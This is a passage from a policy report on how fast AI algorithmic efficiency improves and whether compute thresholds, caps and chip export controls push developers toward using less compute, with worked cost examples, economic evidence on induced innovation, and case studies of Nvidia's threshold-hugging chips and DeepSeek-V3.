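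In the comments on the post, one commenter argued that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look efficient by comparison. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got 16 and 44 times a year, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress. Scher forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

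Epoch AI's review gives a best guess that efficiency rises by a factor of 10 a year when all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho adds that he might give a different number on another day. As a check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same amount of training compute and does substantially better on MMLU. That comparison implies a factor of only 2 to 5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 a year in 2025.

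| Estimate | Models covered | What it measures | Times a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Catch-up to AlexNet | 1.7 | Depends on the target |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | Pre-training efficiency | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models since 2023 | Methods of the most capable models | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
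| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including post-training | 16–60 | 2–200 (80%, for the next year) |
| Epoch AI | Review of earlier estimates | All training compute | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The ranges overlap so much that the figures do not contradict one another. Nearly all the evidence on language models fits a severalfold increase in algorithmic efficiency each year, but the data do not support choosing a factor of 6 over 3 or 10.

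### Why the estimates differ

Catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier. A developer trying to match an existing model knows the goal is achievable and may have read how the first developer did it. It can also use the existing model to produce training data. Catch-up progress matters more for a compute threshold because it determines when other developers can reach a worrying capability with too little compute to trigger the rule.

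Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually more capable one, can greatly reduce the compute needed to catch up with existing models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's performance and took about 3% of the compute. Researchers usually leave the compute used to train the original model out of the smaller model's total, so Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate. Including them lowered the estimated rate of efficiency improvement only from a factor of 6 to a factor of 5 per year. Distillation's effect on the estimate remains uncertain because developers often don't disclose whether they used it, and some models in the main sample may have been partly distilled.

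Better data may account for more of the rise in efficiency than better algorithms do. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, with Llama 2. Qwen3's developers trained it on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which help on benchmarks, whereas Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would easily beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't cover.

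Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of model design and training data experimentally. They compared the effect of the design changes between GPT-2 in 2019 and the later open model OLMo 2 with the effect of the change in training text. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 developers could use collections such as UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole internet and keeps the pages that a trained filter rates as likely to improve a model. The data contributed more than the model design. Patel and Han nevertheless call it a "naive interpretation" to conclude that most of the progress was just data engineering.

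Either kind of saving lowers the FLOP count, but the distinction affects how well the estimates indicate risk. If developers have chosen their data to suit the benchmarks, the compute needed for a benchmark score will have fallen faster than the compute needed for abilities that the benchmarks do not cover, which may include some that worry regulators.

The studies also treat post-training differently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left it out, while the later estimates include some of its effects because they use the scores of finished models. Those effects are large. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Individual post-training techniques studied earlier usually gave gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times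 the training compute. Few developers publish how much compute they use for post-training, so nobody has a reliable yearly rate of improvement for it. Reasoning models also take more computation to run, so an estimate that counts only training compute attributes their whole improvement to greater efficiency, although part of it comes from the extra computation used for each answer.

### Cheaper training and cheaper use

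The price of running a model of a given capability has also been falling. People often cite this as evidence of algorithmic progress, but competition and cheaper chips can lower prices without any change in the number of operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a result from *The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 paper by Gundlach and others that tries to remove both effects. Gundlach and others looked only at open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3 times a year.

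This happens to equal the standard figure for training but does not confirm it, because the compute needed to run a model and the compute needed to train it can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a developer halves a model's parameters and compensates for the lost capability by training it on three times as much text (invented figures). Each answer now needs half as many operations, but by the 6 × parameters × tokens estimate, training compute rises by half. The model is cheaper to use but closer to a compute threshold. Price data are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a threshold becomes less effective.

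### Gains that depend on scale

All the estimates so far use a single multiplier, which assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to identify the inventions responsible for the 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 study of language models implied.

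The researchers began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The researchers changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 times |
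| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the procedure for adjusting parameters | 1.67 times |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function applied inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling signals | 1.09 times |
| A different schedule for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05 times |

Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times less. They then included estimates from other research for changes they could not test well: 2 times for mixture-of-experts networks, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain was about 76 times, less than 1% of 22,000.

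To find the rest, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to F^−0.093 for the Transformer and F^−0.067 for the LSTM, where F is again training compute. The Transformer's curve is steeper. To match a Transformer trained with F operations, an LSTM therefore needs an amount proportional to

F^(0.093/0.067) ≈ F^1.39

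and the Transformer's advantage grows as F^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies that advantage by about 2.4. In their measurements it was 7.9 times at an easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one.

The other gain that depended on scale came from dividing compute better between the size of the network and the amount of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger network. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that the network and the training text should grow at the same rate. Following the older advice is much less efficient only in large training runs.

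Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The unrounded factors multiply to 3,360, a gain of about 2.1 times a year. The first two factors, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. For a developer with only 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of algorithmic progress might have been worth a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware.

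Under these conditions, the rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose developers invent nothing new after the mixture-of-experts Transformer and only train larger ones every year. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. Compared with ordinary Transformers, it stays constant at a factor of 2.

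The results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude because, according to Epoch AI, the largest experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs less than 10^17. If the difference between the two exponents is off by 25%, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers well but not large LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had looked for changes in the scaling exponents in their historical data and found the effect negligible.

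The finding also mainly concerns the switch to Transformers, which were introduced in 2017. Nearly all the models in the estimates since 2023 are already Transformers, yet those estimates still show efficiency rising severalfold each year. Most of that recent progress probably comes from other sources, such as better data, distillation and post-training. Ho makes a similar point in Epoch AI's review, arguing that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do.

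Still, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if a large share of progress depends on scale, a limit on compute would restrain algorithmic efficiency as well as the size of training runs. They mention regulation as one possible limit. Researchers might also fail to recognise the best new methods, since a method that helps only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past improvements favoured large training runs and considers an extreme case of this. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × F, where A is the quality of the algorithms and F is the amount of compute, so better algorithms always raise capability. In the extreme case, capability equals min(A, F) × F. Once A exceeds F, better algorithms do not raise capability until the developer obtains more compute.

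But the same paper also suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were using more compute every year and had little reason to look for other kinds. If so, developers whose compute stopped growing might start looking for methods that save compute at the scale they have, and past rates of efficiency improvement would be a poor guide to what they would find.

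## Whether a compute rule strengthens the incentive to use less compute

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds push developers further in a direction they already want to go. The argument, which he published in his newsletter as *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, has four steps:

1. Compute is a cost.
2. Businesses try to reduce their costs, so developers already look for ways to get the same results with less compute.
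3. A threshold adds a further cost, regulatory scrutiny, to models trained with more than a set amount.
4. Developers therefore have one more reason to use less compute.

Ball contrasts this with the Dodd-Frank Act, a US law that regulates banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. A bank that stays small to avoid stricter rules gives up growth, whereas an AI developer that improves its algorithms to stay below a compute threshold gives up nothing and saves money.

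Most of Ball's evidence concerns the incentive that exists without a law. He cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters, and a rumour that OpenAI had made the versions of GPT-4 it served to customers 80–90% smaller. Parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, and although these examples show that developers economise, they don't show that a threshold makes them economise more. When Ball wrote, no compute threshold in force required more than reporting.

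Developers also want to pay less for a given result, which is different from wanting to use less compute in total. In *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the news site Transformer defends thresholds by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Spending on training runs supports this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses Epoch AI's data to put the training cost at $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. OpenAI's training cost therefore grew about 800-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while algorithms improved every year.

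Ball acknowledges that frontier developers aim for massive scale, but replies that even they want to be efficient. A developer can pursue both by using every efficiency gain to train a better model with the same compute, but this brings it no closer to escaping a threshold. Ball's argument fits best when a developer wants to build a particular model, such as a cheaper equivalent of an existing one.

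Ball later put more weight on a different weakness of thresholds. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that developers may have an incentive to keep models just below the threshold by choosing how they count compute. It asks whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, repeat part of a failed run, or try a technique that turned out to be useless. A developer that is 10% above the threshold under one interpretation may be below it under another, and getting a legal opinion costs less than funding research to improve efficiency.

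A spending test would apply the law to companies that spend a certain amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) set the figure at $1 billion over 36 months, the same amount and period that later appeared in the FRONTIER Act. Under such a test, training one model with less compute would not by itself change a company's legal position. According to the published summary of Ball's September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, companies tend to overstate research spending because it is tax-deductible.

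Ball has supported some laws with compute thresholds. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, but supported its successor, SB 53. When he announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, he spoke favourably of the transparency provisions in the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Those laws impose fairly light duties, and a threshold changes a developer's calculations more when the duties are heavier.

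### What a threshold adds

In the earlier example, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the duties cost $5 million. We also assume here that training costs $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. Three developers each have a particular model in mind, and each finds a way to train it with half the compute.

| Planned run | Compute cost saved | Duties avoided | Duties as a share of the total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
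| 8 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million | None | 0% |
| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | $75 million | $5 million | 6% |
| 10^27 FLOP | $500 million | None | 0% |

Only the middle run drops below the threshold. The smallest was never above it, and the largest, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still above it. The developer of the middle run saves fifteen times as much on compute as on duties. The law therefore adds to the incentive to double efficiency only for planned runs between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

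A larger efficiency gain lets more planned runs fall below the threshold, but it also saves more compute. With a tenfold gain, a developer planning a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP would save $810 million on compute and $5 million on duties, so the duties would make up 0.6% of the total savings.

A developer just above the line can avoid the duties more easily by stopping training slightly earlier. Economists expect firms facing a notch to behave this way. They look for bunching, a cluster of firms or products just on the favorable side of the notch, with a gap on the other. Under the US gas guzzler tax, for example, a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon owes $1,000, and one rated at 22.5 owes nothing. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers adjusted their vehicles' fuel economy so that the ratings just qualified for better tax treatment.

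How much compute a developer would give up depends on what the extra compute is worth to it. Suppose that every doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's value, which means that value rises with the logarithm of compute. Suppose also that the developer had planned the most profitable run of F FLOP, at a price of p per FLOP. Cutting the run to the threshold T then costs the developer

p × [F × ln(F/T) − (F − T)]

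The first term is the value lost by training a smaller model, and the second is the compute saved. For a planned run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer loses $10.5 million in value and saves $10 million, so it would accept the net cost of $500,000 rather than pay $5 million for the duties. For a planned run of 1.5 × 10^26, the cut would cost a net $10.8 million, and the developer would pay for the duties instead. The two options cost the same for a planned run of about 1.33 × 10^26.

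| Cost of the duties | Largest planned run that a developer would cut to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $5 million | 1.33 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $50 million | 2.16 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $100 million | 2.72 × 10^26 FLOP |

The option of cutting the run also limits the incentive to improve algorithms. The developer that planned 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP loses half a million dollars because of the law, so a better algorithm could save it at most that much beyond the ordinary saving on compute. A better algorithm could save the full $5 million only for developers that find cutting the run too expensive.

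Cutting compute without better algorithms also cuts capability, as Heim and Koessler point out, but the reduction is small for a run just above a threshold. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, cutting a run from 1.33 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP raises the loss by about 1.4%. The resulting model would be almost as capable as the original, but the duties would not apply to it.

In practice, developers would have to leave a margin below the threshold for later training. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains that both the California and New York laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and later modifications as well as the initial training. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates that post-training takes 10–20% of a model's training compute. A developer that wanted to stay below 10^26 FLOP would have to stop pre-training at 8 or 9 × 10^25 FLOP,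 and any substantial update could still push the model over the threshold.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff" and that companies may stay just below it. The article also claims that no current model meets the threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. The second claim cannot be right, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with more than a third of the threshold's 10^26 FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites outside analysts who estimated that a few models had already passed the threshold.

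The incentive to stay below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is strongest for a large company approaching it for the first time. Most of the law's duties apply only to large companies, and most of the compliance cost comes with a company's first model above the threshold.

### What the duties cost

Few published estimates of compliance costs exist, and none of those found isolates the cost of crossing a compute threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on ways companies might avoid the AI Act, repeats estimates that complying with the Act as a whole costs as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or up to 17% of development costs. For a training run costing $150 million, €400,000 would be well under 1% of the budget, while 17% would be about $25 million. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, expects American AI rules to cost businesses billions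 of dollars across the economy, but calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable".

Reporting duties alone should cost much less than that. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to implement the federal reporting threshold would have required covered companies to notify the department by email every quarter. *Commerce proposes rule to collect frontier AI and computing cluster data*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced".

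SB 53 requires more, but Brookings says that much of it codifies what the major companies already claim to do. Anthropic endorsed the final version and said it had already adopted most of the practices. For such a company, the added cost may be less than the $5 million in the example.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar point about a more demanding rule, which would require developers to present a structured argument that a model is safe. The paper argues that the few developers covered have enough money to absorb the cost and the legal uncertainty. But even a company with billions in revenue would prefer to keep $5 million if it could easily avoid the duty.

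Delay could be the most expensive of the burdens that a compliance budget leaves out. If a developer expects a new model to earn $2 billion in its first year (an invented figure), each week of delay costs it up to $38 million in lost or postponed sales. SB 53 does not require approval before release, so it need not cause much delay. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a federal evaluation before deployment, and a slow evaluation could cost more than all the paperwork.

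Liability could also matter more than paperwork. SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and would have let the state's attorney general sue for damages. A 1% chance of having to pay $500 million has an expected cost of $5 million, which equals the cost of all the duties in the example. But Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the bill may partly have restated duties developers already had under general law, in which case some of that liability would exist without it.

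SB 53 creates a narrower legal risk. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that employees who suffer retaliation for reporting problems can sue and recover their lawyers' fees. Once an employee makes an initial case, the developer must disprove it. Publishing safety information can also help competitors, although Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* says companies may redact trade secrets.

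Staying just below a threshold may not spare a developer all this attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to notice the incentive and investigate how developers count their compute, which would burden companies both above and below the threshold. Still, if delay and liability raised the total cost of the duties to $50 million, the calculation above implies that a developer would shrink a run planned at more than twice the threshold to get below it. The claim that a threshold adds little to the incentive therefore holds for light duties such as California's, but much less well for a law that can delay a release.

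### What a cap adds

A cap on compute may not strengthen the incentive to improve algorithms, even though a developer that has reached its cap can train a more capable model only by getting more out of the compute it is allowed. This report uses a simple model to illustrate why. The model was constructed for this report and is not drawn from published research.

Let C be training compute and A algorithmic efficiency, so that A × C is effective compute. Let V(A × C) be what a model with that much effective compute is worth to its developer. If A rises slightly while C stays the same, the developer's gain per unit of A is

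C × V′(A × C)

where V′ is the value of one more unit of effective compute. A cap lowers C, which affects this gain in two opposite ways. A better algorithm now improves the use of fewer operations, so it adds less effective compute. But each unit it adds is worth more, because the developer has less effective compute to begin with.

To see which effect is larger, take the derivative of the gain with respect to C:

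V′ + A × C × V″

V″ is the rate at which V′ changes, and it is negative if extra effective compute brings diminishing returns. When the second term outweighs the first, the expression is negative, and lowering C raises the gain. This happens only if V is more sharply curved than a logarithm, which roughly means that doubling effective compute must reduce the value of a further unit by more than half.

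If V is exactly a logarithm, V′ equals 1/(A × C), and the gain is 1/A. C cancels out, so the cap does not affect the gain. The table shows what a developer gains from doubling its efficiency when a cap halves its compute from 10^27 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The value units are arbitrary, so the gains are comparable only within a row.

| Value of a model with effective compute E | Gain without the cap | Gain with the cap | Effect of the cap on the incentive |
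|---|---|---|---|
| √E, less curved than a logarithm | 1.31 | 0.93 | 29% weaker |
| ln E | 0.69 | 0.69 | None |
| −1/E, more curved than a logarithm | 0.05 | 0.10 | Twice as strong |

Nobody knows the shape of V. If a developer valued a model purely by how far it reduced the loss, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law would make V very slightly more curved than a logarithm. A cap that reduced compute to a tenth would then raise the gain from better algorithms by 12%. But developers sell capability, and a small reduction in loss may be worth a great deal if it lets a model do a job that customers will pay for, or almost nothing if existing models already do the job.

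The model covers only one developer, so it leaves out rivalry. Suppose most customers choose whichever AI model is best. Without a cap, a developer that has fallen behind can buy more compute, improve its algorithms or do both. With a cap, every leading developer has the same compute limit, and only better methods can put one ahead. Moving from second place to first could be worth billions even if the developer's AI model improved only modestly. But rivals already compete on algorithms, so the cap adds only the effort they would otherwise have put into outspending each other on compute.

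The model also leaves out the money and chips that a cap frees. A developer that planned a run of 10^27 FLOP at $100 million per 10^26 would have budgeted $1 billion. Under a cap of 10^26, it has $900 million left, along with the chips it would have rented or already owns. It could use these to serve customers, but it could also use them to hire researchers and run thousands of small experiments. In that case the cap would increase research by freeing resources for it, even if the reward for a better algorithm stayed the same.

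Other omitted factors could weaken the incentive. The benefits of some methods appear only in large runs, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found for one memory-saving technique, and a cap would rule out such runs. Regulators might also lower the cap as algorithms improved, which would shorten the time a developer could profit from an improvement. On balance, rivalry and freed resources are better reasons than scarcity alone to expect a cap to encourage efficiency research.

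### When efficiency raises demand for compute

The shape of V also determines whether better algorithms lead a developer to use less compute or more. Better algorithms make effective compute cheaper. If efficiency doubles and the developer buys twice as much effective compute, it uses the same number of FLOP as before. If it buys more than twice as much, it uses more FLOP.

Economists measure this response with an elasticity, ε, the percentage rise in the quantity demanded when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity, the FLOP a developer wants are proportional to

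A^(ε − 1)

Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then doubles its efficiency. If ε is 0.5, it now wants about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If ε is 1.5, it wants 1.13 × 10^26 FLOP and crosses the American threshold because its algorithms have improved.

An elasticity of 1 corresponds to a logarithmic V, and a higher elasticity corresponds to a less curved V. So in the simple model, if better algorithms make a developer want more compute, a cap weakens its incentive to improve them. This is because efficiency gains are less valuable to such a developer when it has less compute.

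Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that demand for compute does rise. The essay responds to the release of DeepSeek's V3, which performed about as well as Llama 3 405B, or better, with roughly a tenth of the training compute of comparable models. Many commentators concluded that developers would need fewer chips. Others cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.

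Epoch AI agrees with the second group's conclusion but not with the analogy. Most energy studies find that the rebound in demand offsets only part of the saving, so total use still falls. Greater efficiency has often increased consumption in water markets, while better fuel economy in cars has tended to reduce costs without raising total use. The outcome depends on the market, and for AI it depends particularly on how easily AI can replace other things people spend money on, such as human labour.

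The essay gives two reasons for expecting AI spending to rise. Better algorithms improve the expected results of very large training runs, which makes those runs more attractive. Cheaper AI services can also replace human work in more jobs, which increases demand for running models. Distillation is a partial exception because it mainly helps developers match existing capabilities and does little to make the largest runs more worthwhile.

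Spending on compute for AI rose more than a thousandfold in the deep learning era while algorithms improved rapidly. Epoch AI reasonably says this contradicts the idea that algorithmic progress always lowers spending. It is weaker evidence that algorithmic progress caused the rise, because investors also became more confident in AI and chips improved. The spending total also includes compute for serving customers, which no training threshold counts.

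Demand also doesn't have to keep rising. The price of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. US spending on computing infrastructure grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of GDP. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, and thinks the same could happen to AI if it stopped improving at about the level of current chatbots. Developers would then use better algorithms mainly to cut costs, and Ball's description of compute as something businesses try to reduce would fit them better than it does now.

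### Dearer inputs and the direction of invention

The economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Hicks was thinking mainly of labour.

His theory fits a chip limit best, because a chip shortage can raise the price of every FLOP. It predicts that a threshold will have little effect on a developer whose compute use is far above or below it. For a developer that wants more compute than a cap allows, the cap acts like a very high price on the extra compute.

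Even a higher price for compute can reduce the reward for saving it, if developers respond by buying much less. An algorithm that needs 1% less compute saves a developer about 1% of its compute bill. If the price of compute doubles and the developer buys a third less, its bill rises by a third, and so does the reward for saving compute. If it buys 60% less, the bill and the reward both fall by a fifth.

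The economist W. E. G. Salter raised another objection in 1960. He argued that a business wants to reduce its total costs and does not care which input the saving comes from. A developer facing more expensive chips might therefore look for savings wherever they were easiest to find, for example in data collection or staff costs. Some of the best evidence on whether scarcity redirects invention comes from energy.

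Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied room air conditioners, central air conditioners and gas water heaters sold in the US between 1958 and 1993. They tracked the price, energy use and other features of the models on sale, which let them separate general improvement from improvement aimed at saving energy. Energy prices affected the direction of innovation for some of the products but not others, and did not affect the overall rate.

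Higher energy prices also changed which available designs manufacturers sold, and this response became much stronger after the government required energy labels. Rising energy prices are estimated to account for roughly a quarter to a half of the improvement in average efficiency after 1973, so a large part of the improvement would have happened without the price increases.

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies. When energy prices rose by 10%, the share of patents in those technologies eventually rose by about 3.5%, with more than half of that effect coming within five years. He also found that inventors patented more where existing knowledge gave them something useful to build on.

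Applying Popp's estimate to AI is speculative, because patents measure inventive effort rather than efficiency gains, but it gives a sense of scale. Duties of $5 million raise the cost of a $150 million training run by 3.3%. If that worked like a 3.3% rise in the price of energy, the share of research devoted to saving compute would grow by about 1.2%. Even this overstates the law's effect, since the duties do not raise the price of each FLOP. A chip limit that doubled the price of compute would increase the share by about 28%.

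A compute rule may also change AI developers' priorities less than higher energy prices changed those of appliance makers. Appliance makers had paid little attention to energy when it was cheap, whereas AI developers already spend heavily on compute and improve their algorithmic efficiency severalfold each year. But a cap could cut a developer's compute by far more than any energy price rise in these studies cut a manufacturer's energy use. For limits that severe, cases in which people lost access to an input are better evidence than gradual changes in price.

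## What happened when inputs were limited: AI chips, supercomputers, fishing and farmland

US controls on selling AI chips to China are the most severe limit any government has yet placed on AI compute. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell the fastest chips there. If losing access to an input makes people much better at doing without it, we should see that improvement among Chinese AI developers. Governments have also limited supercomputers, fishing boats and farmland over longer periods, and the results are easier to measure.

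### Chips designed to the limit

The 2022 rule defined restricted chips by their total processing power and the speed of their connections (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*). Processing power was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it worked on. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on that measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

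About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It then did the same to the newer H100 and sold the result as the H800. For AI work, both chips calculated as fast as the originals.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for any chip scoring 4,800 or more. To catch weaker chips that buyers might combine, it added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring 2,400 or more came under the controls if its density was at least 1.6, and a chip scoring 1,600 or more if its density was at least 3.2. Nvidia responded to the new rules with three new chips.

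| Chip | Rule in force | Processing score | Other measure | Line it stayed below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 2022 | 4,992 | Links of 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| H800 | 2022 | About 15,800 | Links of 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| H20 | 2023 | 2,368 | Density 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
| L20 | 2023 | 1,912 | Density 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 2023 | 1,544 | Density 5.2 | Score of 1,600 |

This is one of the clearest cases of bunching. The H20 fell 1.3% below its threshold, and the three chips of 2023 each fell just below a different one. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off, she would control it "the very next day", but the department did not require licences for the H20 until April 2025.

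Nvidia stood to lose a lot if its chips crossed these lines. According to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), the company held about 95% of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened, and China once supplied 13% of its revenue. It could also spread the cost of one redesign over hundreds of thousands of chips. An AI developer that stays below a compute threshold usually avoids a much smaller cost, and would have to decide again for each large model.

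The rule did not count memory speed, so a chip designed to the limit could still be fast at some tasks. The H20 calculates at about 15% of the H100's speed, but it reads from memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. Memory speed matters most when a model is generating text, so the H20 was good for serving users but poor for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls also cannot by themselves prevent a buyer from combining many weaker chips or renting stronger ones through a cloud company.

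### What DeepSeek-V3 saved

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle long texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million comes to $5.576 million. The widely repeated figure of under $6 million covers only this final run and excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments.

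V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or beat, and a third of the European Union's higher threshold.

A comparison with Meta shows where the saving came from. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours on unrestricted H100s for the 405-billion version, which works out at 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. DeepSeek's pre-training works out at 1.23 × 10^18 as well. DeepSeek got as much arithmetic out of each restricted chip as Meta got out of each unrestricted one, so practically all of the elevenfold difference in chip-hours comes from doing fewer operations. (DeepSeek used a number format that lets the chip run faster, so Meta was using its chips closer to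 their limit.)

V3's operation count is low mainly because of its mixture-of-experts design. Most of the network consists of small subnetworks called experts. Each token passes through one expert that all tokens share and 8 others that a router picks from a set of 256. A conventional network with as many parameters would need 18 times as many operations per token. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional network would need fewer parameters to perform equally well. Gundlach and colleagues used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs in general.

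This design reduces arithmetic but requires more communication. The experts are on different chips, so tokens have to travel between servers, and DeepSeek found that moving data took about as long as computing with it. Doing one after the other would have made the job take about twice as long. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, lets the chips do both at once by pairing one batch of data moving forwards through the network with another moving backwards. DeepSeek also limited the traffic by sending each token to at most four servers.

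DeepSeek also stored most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations. In trials on two smaller models, this changed the loss by less than 0.25%. To limit errors, DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value affected only its own group, and kept the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision.

| Technique | What it saves | Size of the saving | Lowers training FLOP? |
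|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations per token | 37 of 671 billion parameters in use | Yes |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Up to half the running time | No |
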